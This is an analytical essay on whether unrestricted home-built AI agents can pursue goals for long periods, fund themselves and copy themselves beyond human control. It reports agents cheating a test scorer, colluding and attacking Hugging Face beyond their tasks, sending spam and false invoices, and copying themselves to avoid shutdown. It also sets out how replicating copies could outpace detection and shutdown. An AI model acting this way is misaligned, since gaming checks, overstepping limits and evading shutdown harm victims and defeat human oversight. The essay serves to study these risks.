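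METR warns that an agent's time horizon is not how long it can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete. An agent with a one-hour horizon can also run for a month, doing short jobs or making no progress.

Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Metavert found in October that METR's page listed no updates since May. These figures therefore leave out the best models of late 2026.

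They are also of little use for judging recent open-weight models. The last one in METR's log is Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025 with a horizon of roughly an hour. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, but that their horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At the open-weight rate, a one-hour horizon in November 2025 would have grown to about ten hours by December 2026. This is an extrapolation from a handful of open-weight models, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

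METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score the result. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. An unrestricted agent that has to deal with strangers, spam filters and broken websites would probably manage less than its horizon suggests.

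Some harmful goals, however, don't need a long horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems don't build on each other. Sending abusive messages to a list of people is this kind of work, and so was much of MJ Rathbun's finding and fixing of bugs in different projects. A model that can do one such job reliably needs only a timer to keep doing it. Breaking into a well-defended company is different, because each discovery affects what the agent should try next.

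### Drifting from a goal and pursuing it half-heartedly

An agent can be capable of every step of a task and still drift from its goal. Arike, Donoway, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and measured how far their behaviour departed from a neutral baseline. The tests either exposed agents to competing goals in their environment or required them to pursue a different goal first as a means to the assigned one. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt their behaviour over long periods and when they faced adversarial pressure. Agents of different ability also varied greatly in how well they kept to their goals.

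The researchers attribute part of the drift to pattern-matching. As the record of a session grows, the model becomes more likely to continue the pattern of its recent actions. Suppose a builder tells an agent to raise money and then spend it on a publicity campaign. After hundreds of fundraising steps, most of the text in the model's context is about fundraising, so the model is most likely to keep fundraising. An agent with a destructive goal could get stuck the same way at an ordinary early stage, such as opening accounts or earning money.

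A later study using the same code, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), concludes that contextual pressure can undermine an agent's goals. Home-built agents often face such pressure because their prompts contain old notes, web pages and other people's messages. Restating the goal in a persona file doesn't remove this competing text. The agents in the 2025 study are several generations old, so current models may drift less in the same tests.

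An agent may keep its goal but pursue it weakly, which is a separate problem from drift. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has for a given goal. For example, a model might be able to search travel sites and compare prices when asked to do each separately, but settle for the third flight it sees when told to find the cheapest. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require several abilities together, and most of the models were not fully goal-directed.

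*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined both an agent's actions and its internal activity. The agent did well when the researchers changed a task without making it harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. It did less well on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it. The paper also warns that consistent failure may come from a lack of ability rather than a lack of direction. Likewise, someone watching a hobbyist's agent do nothing useful cannot easily tell whether it has lost its goal or doesn't know how to pursue it.

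### A simulated year in business

The longest controlled tests come from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses. The original test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), had models manage a simulated vending machine. Each decision was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. Every model also had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly linked to when the model's context window filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

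The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders. It loses if it cannot pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the models write 60 to 100 million tokens on average.

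The table combines the current leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $9,235 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $8,314 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | $8,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $8,018 |

These results suggest that language-model agents don't always fail on long runs. If every message had to be right, an agent that got each one right 99.9% of the time would get through 3,000 messages only 5% of the time. But the leading models finish the year with many times their starting money, so they must be recovering from mistakes or making mistakes that don't matter much. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year.

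GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 show that open-weight models can do this too. Within the simulation, either would meet most of the conditions for a persistent optimizer, since it keeps one goal, deals with obstacles and makes progress that Andon Labs can measure in dollars. But each model gets a clear instruction, well-designed tools and a goal whose results appear in its bank balance each day. An agent told to "cause as much trouble as possible" would get no such feedback. The models are also not good at the job by human standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. That is about four times the best model's balance.

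### Three days in the real world

Agents have done much worse with real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and had sent 2,797 spam emails and invoices for $12,431 to strangers.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the test, and one called Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. Waiting can be sensible when an agent expects a reply, but it is hard to justify for more than half of a three-day test. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, these agents had abilities they didn't use. A builder can shorten such pauses with a timer like OpenClaw's heartbeat, though the agent may still do nothing useful when it wakes.

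Qwen 3.8 behaved more like a persistent optimizer, keeping the same goal when it had to change methods. It sent so many emails that the providers blocked it, then began sending strangers invoices through the payment company Stripe for work it had not done. It did this without a destructive goal and apparently without anyone having removed its refusals. It still failed the last condition, measurable progress, because nobody paid.

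Andon Labs published a similar test in December 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude's five businesses made 11 sales between them, Gemini's made one and Astra's made none. Astra still lost the least, an average of $89 per business, mainly because it spent so little.

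Neither test is strong evidence that the agents could not persist. Few people could start a profitable business in three days, and Andon Labs had banned cold outreach, one of the quickest ways to find customers. The tests show that even the best models of 2026 can work for days in the real world without making progress. Hobbyists' agents, with weaker models and worse tools, would presumably do no better at earning money. Causing harm may be easier, since the spam and false invoices reached real people even though they brought in no money.

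### Consistent errors and random errors

An agent that fails may be heading steadily for the wrong place or wandering. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide errors into these two kinds with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose three agents have to keep a room at 20°C, and each chooses a temperature twice.

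| Agent | Choices | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 23°, 23° | 23° | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 17°, 23° | 20° | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| Mixed | 20°, 24° | 22° | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The steady and erratic agents have the same total error, but the steady one acts as if it had a different goal, a room at 23°C, while the erratic one pursues no particular goal. The last column shows what Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence", which would be low for an agent that persistently optimizes for the wrong goal and high for a noisy one.

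The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice exams, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error came from variance. Longer runs tend to go with harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more erratic, though about as accurate.

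On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions their errors were less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

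Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number. That works for exam questions, but an agent cannot send an email 30 times and average the results. Hägele and colleagues point out that real actions are often irreversible and that variance usually builds up over a run unless something corrects it. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

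There are several reasons to doubt that this reassuring result applies to hobbyists' agents, which often run with little correction. Error-incoherence measures the share of an agent's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. If an agent's squared bias falls from 50 to 1 and its variance from 50 to 9, the share from variance rises from 50% to 90%, even though total error falls from 100 to 10. A very capable agent could therefore score as a "hot mess" on its few failures while pursuing its goal effectively the rest of the time.

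Hägele and colleagues measured errors against the right answer. An unrestricted agent's target is whatever its builder wrote, so an agent told to harass someone makes no error by that target when it does so consistently. The researchers believe the goals used for training in their tasks had no serious mistakes, but they worry that where such mistakes exist, they would come to account for most of the error as models improve. A hobbyist who writes a destructive goal deliberately creates the same mismatch between the agent's goal and the right one.

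It is also unclear how far long runs cause erratic behaviour and how far they result from it, because a confused agent may take more steps. The paper doesn't investigate the mechanism. Its models date from 2025, and its tasks are much shorter than a simulated year of selling snacks, which newer models complete without visible decline. The paper is good evidence that unsupervised agents will often fail in random ways on hard tasks, but weak evidence that a persistent agent cannot exist.

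### The gap between open and closed models

Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap on the index is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs finds that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, trail Western models by about 111 days on Vending-Bench 2.

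Open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matches the scores of closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag also varies between models released at the same time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

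Hobbyists who run agents on their own computers face a further delay, because those computers cannot hold the largest models. Compression can reduce each parameter to about half a byte. A model with 35 billion parameters then needs about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes and leaves some room for the agent's text. A model with 397 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes, far more than any single consumer card has.

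Epoch AI's index includes hosted versions of Qwen models of both sizes, released in February 2026. The larger one scored 146.1 and the smaller one 144.9, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier. On this measure, a model that fits on a home computer trails the best closed models by most of a year, though a compressed copy may do somewhat worse than the hosted version. The index consists largely of shorter tasks, and the smaller model could fall further behind on long ones.

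Even so, home models are now far more capable than the models the first hobbyist agents used. GPT-4, which Auto-GPT used in the spring of 2023, scored 126, about 19 points below the smaller Qwen model. That difference is more than twice the current gap between open and closed models. The loops and dead ends of 2023 are therefore very weak evidence of what a home-built agent can do now.

Speed is another limit. A home computer producing 50 tokens a second without a pause would need two to three and a half weeks to write the 60 to 100 million tokens of one Vending-Bench 2 run. A slow agent can still be persistent, but it does less work each day and has more time in which to break down. Renting faster hardware or paying for a hosted model removes this limit, but few hobbyists would pay for long at the rate of the Bottleneck Labs test. Its seven agents used about $2,800 worth of model access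 in three days, or $400 each, even though they were idle for much of the time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest known case of agents pursuing a goal for days despite serious obstacles. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

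Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they looked for a way to cheat and that within four hours the group had a method that worked for any task. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they got their answers, so they spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

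METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and less to steal answers. Some also wanted shared tools and passwords, and many generally tended to help their peers. They recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. The ordinary goal of passing a test led, through a series of intermediate aims, to a serious attack that did not require any wish to harm Hugging Face or escape human control.

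The agents clearly kept their goal, changed their methods and continued without prompting, but their progress is harder to judge. They reached technical milestones that METR thinks single agents of similar ability could not have reached, but by July 13 they had found no general way past the scorer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on. Their original cheat would probably have worked. METR finds it hard to say how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much distracted them.

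The group also sustained the effort more than any single agent did. One agent started the message board and later passed its research to another that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. When a large share of the runs ended on July 12, work on the attack dropped sharply.

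A hobbyist has no comparable model. The agents ran mainly on an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. A hobbyist also couldn't afford the computing power to run so many agents. METR and its partner used about $400,000 worth of model access just to analyse the records.

If open-weight models continue to lag closed models in hacking ability by as much as they do now, they would reach the level of July's public closed models in early 2027. Matching the unreleased model would presumably take longer, and a hobbyist would still have far fewer agents to share the work.

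### Long runs without refusals

None of these long runs is known to have used a model with its refusals removed, and the tests of uncensored models described earlier covered only short jobs. This evidence therefore doesn't show how long an uncensored open-weight model holds to a goal on its own, which is the measurement needed to settle the question.

Removing a model's refusals could make it more or less likely to finish a long run. An ordinary model given a harmful goal might refuse at any step, and a single refusal would interrupt the work. If it refused at 1% of steps, it would get through 100 steps without a refusal only 37% of the time. An uncensored model would rarely stop for this reason. But if the edit that removed refusals also lowered the share of correct steps from 99.9% to 99.8%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error would fall from 37% to 14%. For a harmless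 goal, which an ordinary model would accept anyway, the edit would have no benefit to offset any loss of accuracy.

A useful experiment would run the same open-weight model before and after abliteration, in the same scaffold and on hardware that hobbyists own. Each run would need to last several weeks, because goal drift and bad notes take time to build up. The experiment would also need many runs, because results vary so much between them. One task could be harmless, such as raising a simulated bank balance, and a second could be something ordinary models tend to refuse. Vending-Bench 2 already provides most of what the harmless task needs.

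## Whether an agent can outlast its builder

The agents in those long tests ran on other people's money and computers, and they stopped when the testers ended the run. To outlast its builder, an agent would have to get its own money and computers or keep using someone else's without anybody noticing.

A scheduled job on a forgotten machine can run unnoticed for years, but a running process is not necessarily an agent that is still pursuing its goal. Suppose the owner of the concert-list agent moves abroad and leaves the computer switched on at a relative's house. The timer still starts the agent every Friday, but once the email account expires, the agent records the same error each week and nobody gets the list. Meanwhile, the relative pays about $1 a day for electricity, if the computer draws 300 watts and power costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. To keep pursuing its goal, the agent would have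 to detect the failure, find another way to send the list and pay for it if necessary.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to manage without such help and sets out four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for everything and can end the agent by closing its accounts. At the second, the agent covers its own operating costs, so its expected revenue must at least equal them, but it still depends on one host. At the third, it copies itself from host to host, and new copies must appear faster than people shut old ones down. At the fourth, it also rewrites its methods and code as conditions change.

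### Covering the running costs

To outlast its builder, an agent must first be able to cover its operating costs from income or savings. These costs include running the model, renting a computer, paying for tools and transactions, and redoing failed work. A hypothetical agent that starts with $100, earns $5 a day and spends $6 a day would run out of money after 100 days.

Breaking even on average is not enough, because income varies. Suppose another agent gains or loses exactly $1 each day. If the odds are even, it will eventually go broke, however much it starts with. If it has a 51% chance of a gain, it makes an average of 2 cents a day. Its chance of eventually going broke is then 67% if it starts with $10, but 2% if it starts with $100. A builder who leaves a generous sum behind can therefore make an agent last much longer.

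Real costs are higher than in these examples. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety group Palisade Research, puts the price of renting one data-centre graphics card at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about $29 a day. That would just cover the cheapest rental, but the figure is for only one week and comes from the builder's LinkedIn post.

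Agents have done worse in controlled tests, where none of those that ran real businesses for Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs made a profit. Even at GPT-6.2 Astra's modest rate of loss, $1,000 would have run out in about five weeks.

Qu and colleagues are more hopeful about freelance work. They cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, as evidence that agents can earn more than they cost on some tasks. Scores have risen steeply since they wrote. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. But agents in this test are given their projects, and a self-supporting agent would also have to find clients, pass identity checks and collect payment. Qu and colleagues accept that this gap is large, and add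 that platforms ban automated accounts and that strangers could trick an agent into sending them its funds.

Getting paid is easier than it once was. An agent can hold cryptocurrency in a wallet controlled by whoever has the key, without a bank checking anyone's identity, and some model providers and cloud services accept cryptocurrency.

An unrestricted agent could also turn to crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illegal work pays better. They see safety training as a partial safeguard, but the builder of an unrestricted agent has removed it. An agent that breaks into other people's computers could skip the first condition, because its victims would pay for the hardware and electricity, and its survival would then depend entirely on the second. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a prototype that works this way, described in *AI Agents Enable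 Adaptive Computer Worms*. It runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over and uses them to plan an attack on each new target.

### Copying faster than others shut it down

An agent with plenty of money still stops running if its only host closes its account. Copies on other hosts protect against that if the agent can make them quickly enough.

Suppose each copy of an agent produces a new copy with probability 0.12 per day and gets shut down with probability 0.10 per day. A line that starts from a single copy will probably die out, even though the number of copies grows on average by about 2% a day and doubles every five weeks.

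A simple birth-death model shows why. It assumes that the rates stay constant and that the copies' fates are independent. Let q be the probability that a line started by one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is either a shutdown, with probability 0.10/0.22, or a copying, with probability 0.12/0.22. After a shutdown the line is finished. After a copying there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

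q = 0.10/0.22 + (0.12/0.22) × q²

The solution that applies here is q = 0.10/0.12, so about 83% of lines eventually die out. Most of these extinctions come early, when a few unlucky days can wipe out a line. About 69% of lines are gone within 30 days and 81% within 100 days. At day 100, the average across all lines is 7.4 copies, but most lines have none and the survivors average about 39.

Starting with more copies quickly improves the odds of survival. The probability that ten independent copies all fail to leave a surviving line is 0.83¹⁰, or 16%, and with 25 copies it falls to 1%. If shutdowns are at least as frequent as copying, extinction is certain whatever the starting number.

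Both assumptions favour the agent. Copies that share a cloud provider, a wallet or a recognizable habit can all disappear on the same day, and defenders who have found one copy know what to look for. Assuming constant rates also ignores the agent's budget. Copying protects a profitable agent from shutdown, but it makes an unprofitable one run out of money sooner. If the agent that loses $1 a day divides its $100 among ten copies, each with the original's income and costs, all ten go broke in ten days.

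### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to build agents that earn and reproduce. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a computing company, launched it on December 25, 2024. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months through social media posts and blockchain records, and interviewed its core developers twice.

Each agent creates a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly as a joke or a gamble. It promotes the coin on the social network X and pays for its computing from the proceeds. It runs inside protected hardware, so not even the machine's owner can read its keys or change its code. If the total value of its token reaches $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days, the program creates a child agent with slightly altered settings. Otherwise, the agent destroys itself.

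The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. The average number of children per agent rose from two to three, then fell to 0.7, 0.25 and zero. By May 18, 2025, all 13 were gone, so none had lasted five months. The original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a token worth $1.1 million on paper.

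The money came from people speculating on the tokens, not from payment for work. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money flowed into the first two children's tokens almost at once. The family faded when enthusiasm for meme coins did. Hu and Rong don't give the agents' income or computing bills, or say how much of the original's balance was in its own token, which would have lost value if the agent had tried to sell a lot of it. If the whole $114,000 were spendable, it could pay for 6 to 13 years of renting a graphics card at Palisade's prices. An early windfall could therefore keep a process running long after the agent had stopped achieving anything.

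Spore.fun's founding rule was that only AI may create AI and people may only watch, but people intervened at important moments. Traders and bots known as snipers bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, which drove away ordinary buyers. The developers responded with two rounds of new code, which later generations depended on. They also kept a kill switch. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out the first generation, but the original agent survived, so they may mean its early attempts to launch child tokens.

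X also had power over the agents. It caps the number of posts per day, requires a verified phone number for accounts that use its developer tools, and can suspend any bot it considers manipulative. The protected hardware stopped people from tampering with the agents' code, but an agent that X had banned could no longer advertise its coin.

Spore.fun met both of Qu and colleagues' conditions for a few weeks during a boom. This is weak evidence that agents could meet them in normal times, because the income depended on the experiment's novelty and the agents' best defences came from their developers.

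### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in 2026, is a free program for agents that are meant to pay their own running costs through honest work. The user supplies a name and a first instruction. The program then creates a wallet and starts a loop much like OpenClaw's, with a timer and a persona file that the agent writes. A successful agent can rent another machine for a child agent, put money in the child's wallet and write its first instruction.

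The first condition is money, according to the program's description: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent with enough credit uses a leading model. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and wakes less often, and at zero it stops. These cutbacks save money but make the agent less capable when it most needs new income. An agent in trouble may therefore be unlikely to recover.

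Conway Research reports no earnings, customers or lifespans, so its description is evidence of what the program is designed to do, not of whether any automaton has ever covered its costs. The agents also depend heavily on people. They run on Conway's own cloud service, and the creator, who goes by Sigil, mentions buying more servers to make room for them. If that service closed, parents and children there would all stop together, the kind of shared failure that the birth-death model leaves out.

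Every automaton also has a "constitution" that forbids harm, spam and fraud, and requires the agent to accept death rather than break its first law. The agent cannot edit these rules, but a builder who deleted them would have a scaffold designed for survival with no restriction on how the agent survives.

### Agents that copy themselves

The second condition first requires an agent that can copy itself. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues split that ability into obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on a new machine and staying there. They tested five leading models and found that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the separate parts.

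Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai got further in the same year with an easier task. According to Air and colleagues, the Fudan agents had access to the target machine from the start, so they didn't have to break in. Of the 32 models tested, 11 copied themselves after receiving prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Some of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. One 32-billion-parameter model succeeded in 70% of its attempts.

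Air and colleagues tested intrusion and copying together. In each run, an agent had to find a flaw in a website, take control of the machine behind it, and set up a working copy of a model there, along with its scaffold and instructions. The table shows results for the first target.

| Model | Attempts | Refused | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
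| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The often-quoted 33% rate for Qwen3.6-27B excludes runs in which the model refused. Including them lowers the rate to 27%. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the closed Claude and GPT models copied Qwen. The two Claude models are nine months apart, which is roughly how long it takes before a home computer can run a model of similar ability.

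The largest Qwen model refused 62% of the time. Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the models they used, and a version fine-tuned to comply would presumably have refused far less. If everything else stayed the same, its success rate over all attempts would rise from 7% to 19%. In this case, removing refusals would make an agent more persistent as well as more compliant.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt, and without further help it spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The last copy was still working when they stopped the test. This proves that such a chain is possible but gives little evidence of how often one would succeed. In separate tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and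 6% on the third. At those rates, an agent would succeed three times in a row about once in 900 tries, though a real agent could retry or attack several machines at once.

### Cheap devices

Palisade's agents needed targets with expensive graphics cards. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman looked at whether much cheaper hardware would be enough. They report that a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Ordinary malware cannot adapt to an unfamiliar device in this way.

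The researchers also bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the researchers set this up themselves, so they were testing whether the hardware could run a model at all, and no agent did any copying.

In the third experiment, agents tried to spread through eight simulated Android devices on an isolated network. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole cycle. It installed a small model on all eight devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough estimate and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

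Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026). The first two points are largely right. GLM-5.2 was too big for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a different, smaller model on them. The devices had an open port that required no login, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in, and Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound. The third point is less convincing. GLM-5.2 solved the problems that came up during installation without being told how to solve each one, and the weaker open-weight models failed in the same test.

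Speed is a bigger obstacle to running a capable agent on TV boxes. An agent could stay on the boxes for a long time while getting almost nothing done. Together, the 15 boxes would generate 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, and at that rate one run of Vending-Bench 2 would take between five and eight years.

Running many copies could make up for some of this. 华尔街见闻 cites the researchers' example of Kimwolf, a network of more than 2 million hijacked devices, mostly TV boxes and routers. Divided into groups of 15, those devices could run about 133,000 copies. But each copy would still be slow, so the network would mainly suit jobs that split into many separate pieces, such as posting abuse or guessing passwords.

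Small models also make more mistakes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer and gave it control of three devices. The model reported switching on a garage light that does not exist.

### Outside the laboratory

No one is known to have released a self-copying agent that carries its own model. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, points out that malware has copied itself for decades and that Palisade planted the flaws its agents found. Several obstacles to a real release are well understood, though some matter more than others.

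The most common objection is that the models are too large. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not currently replicate because of the resources it needs. That is probably true of the largest models, but a hobbyist's agent would use a small one. The largest model in Palisade's tests took up 119 gigabytes, while one with 27 billion parameters compresses to about 14, which an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second could transfer in under 20 minutes. Some of Palisade's agents also found they could download the model from Hugging Face instead of sending it. Since modified models stay available online for years, an agent may only need to carry a few pages of text.

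Suitable hardware is harder to find, because few computers reachable from the internet have a good enough graphics card. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding machines that are both powerful enough and easy enough to break into. They did not test this, because they told the agent which machine to attack.

Critics also expect monitoring to catch such an agent, since large transfers and busy graphics cards are conspicuous. Air and colleagues answer that a new copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. If detection happened at a constant rate and led straight to a shutdown, that median would mean losing about 7% of copies a day. The number of copies would then grow on average if each made one more every two weeks. But the 10-day figure comes from intruders who were mostly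 trying to stay hidden. A language model running at full power on someone else's graphics card would be easier to spot, though nobody may be monitoring an old TV box in a living room.

The most serious objection to the measured rates is that the test targets were weak. Each of Palisade's websites had a single easy flaw and no defences, and stored a password that opened the machine behind it, which real sites rarely do. A success rate of 33% on these sites could fall close to zero on a typical company server. It could also stay fairly high on neglected machines, and attackers can choose their targets. Models have also improved quickly at hacking since May, so the best current ones would probably score higher on the same tests.

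Nobody can yet estimate the rates in the second condition. The experiments measure how often a copy succeeds once an agent has found a suitable machine, but the copying rate also depends on how many such machines there are and how fast an agent finds them. The shutdown rate depends on how defenders respond, and they have never faced this kind of agent.

### Whether the copies keep the goal

Even a line of copies that survives may not keep pursuing what its builder wanted. Copying written instructions exactly is an easy way to preserve a goal, and in Palisade's four-country run each copy passed on the original prompt unchanged. But that prompt asked only for intrusion and copying, so the run does not show whether the copies would have kept up some other project while spreading.

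A copy may also refuse the kind of instructions that the original followed, so a chain of copies running an ordinary model could end with that refusal. On Palisade's third target, the largest Qwen model refused in 327 of 421 runs, after refusing in none of 114 on the second.

Memory is another source of change. The first two children in Spore.fun, Adam and Eve, had identical code. After a short time on X, Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement in its offspring, while Eve welcomed suggestions. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to what each had stored from its conversations. Users also found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times, because it saved everything it received.

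Inherited notes can also help agents copy themselves. In Anthropic's tests, agents that received troubleshooting notes from earlier generations raised their rate of successful installations from 45% to as much as 84%, 华尔街见闻 reports. The tests did not examine whether notes would also keep a line of agents on its original task.

Qu and colleagues set the problem aside by considering only agents that never rewrite their main objective. Automaton doesn't have this restriction, because each parent writes its child's first instruction and each agent writes its own persona file. If those texts vary, some agents will spend more money and time on copying themselves and less on the builder's project, and those agents will tend to leave more descendants. After enough generations, a line that someone started to harass a politician could consist mostly of agents that earn money, copy themselves and no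 longer mention the politician.

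## Whether one persistent agent among many is enough

Most home-built agents probably stall, run out of money or wander off their goals. People who worry about them reply that the typical agent doesn't matter, because one exception could do the damage. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many people build agents.
2. They choose different models, goals, persona files and levels of supervision, so their agents behave differently.
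3. A few of them want an agent that is relentless or destructive.
4. The outcome depends on the most goal-directed agent that anyone builds, not the typical one.

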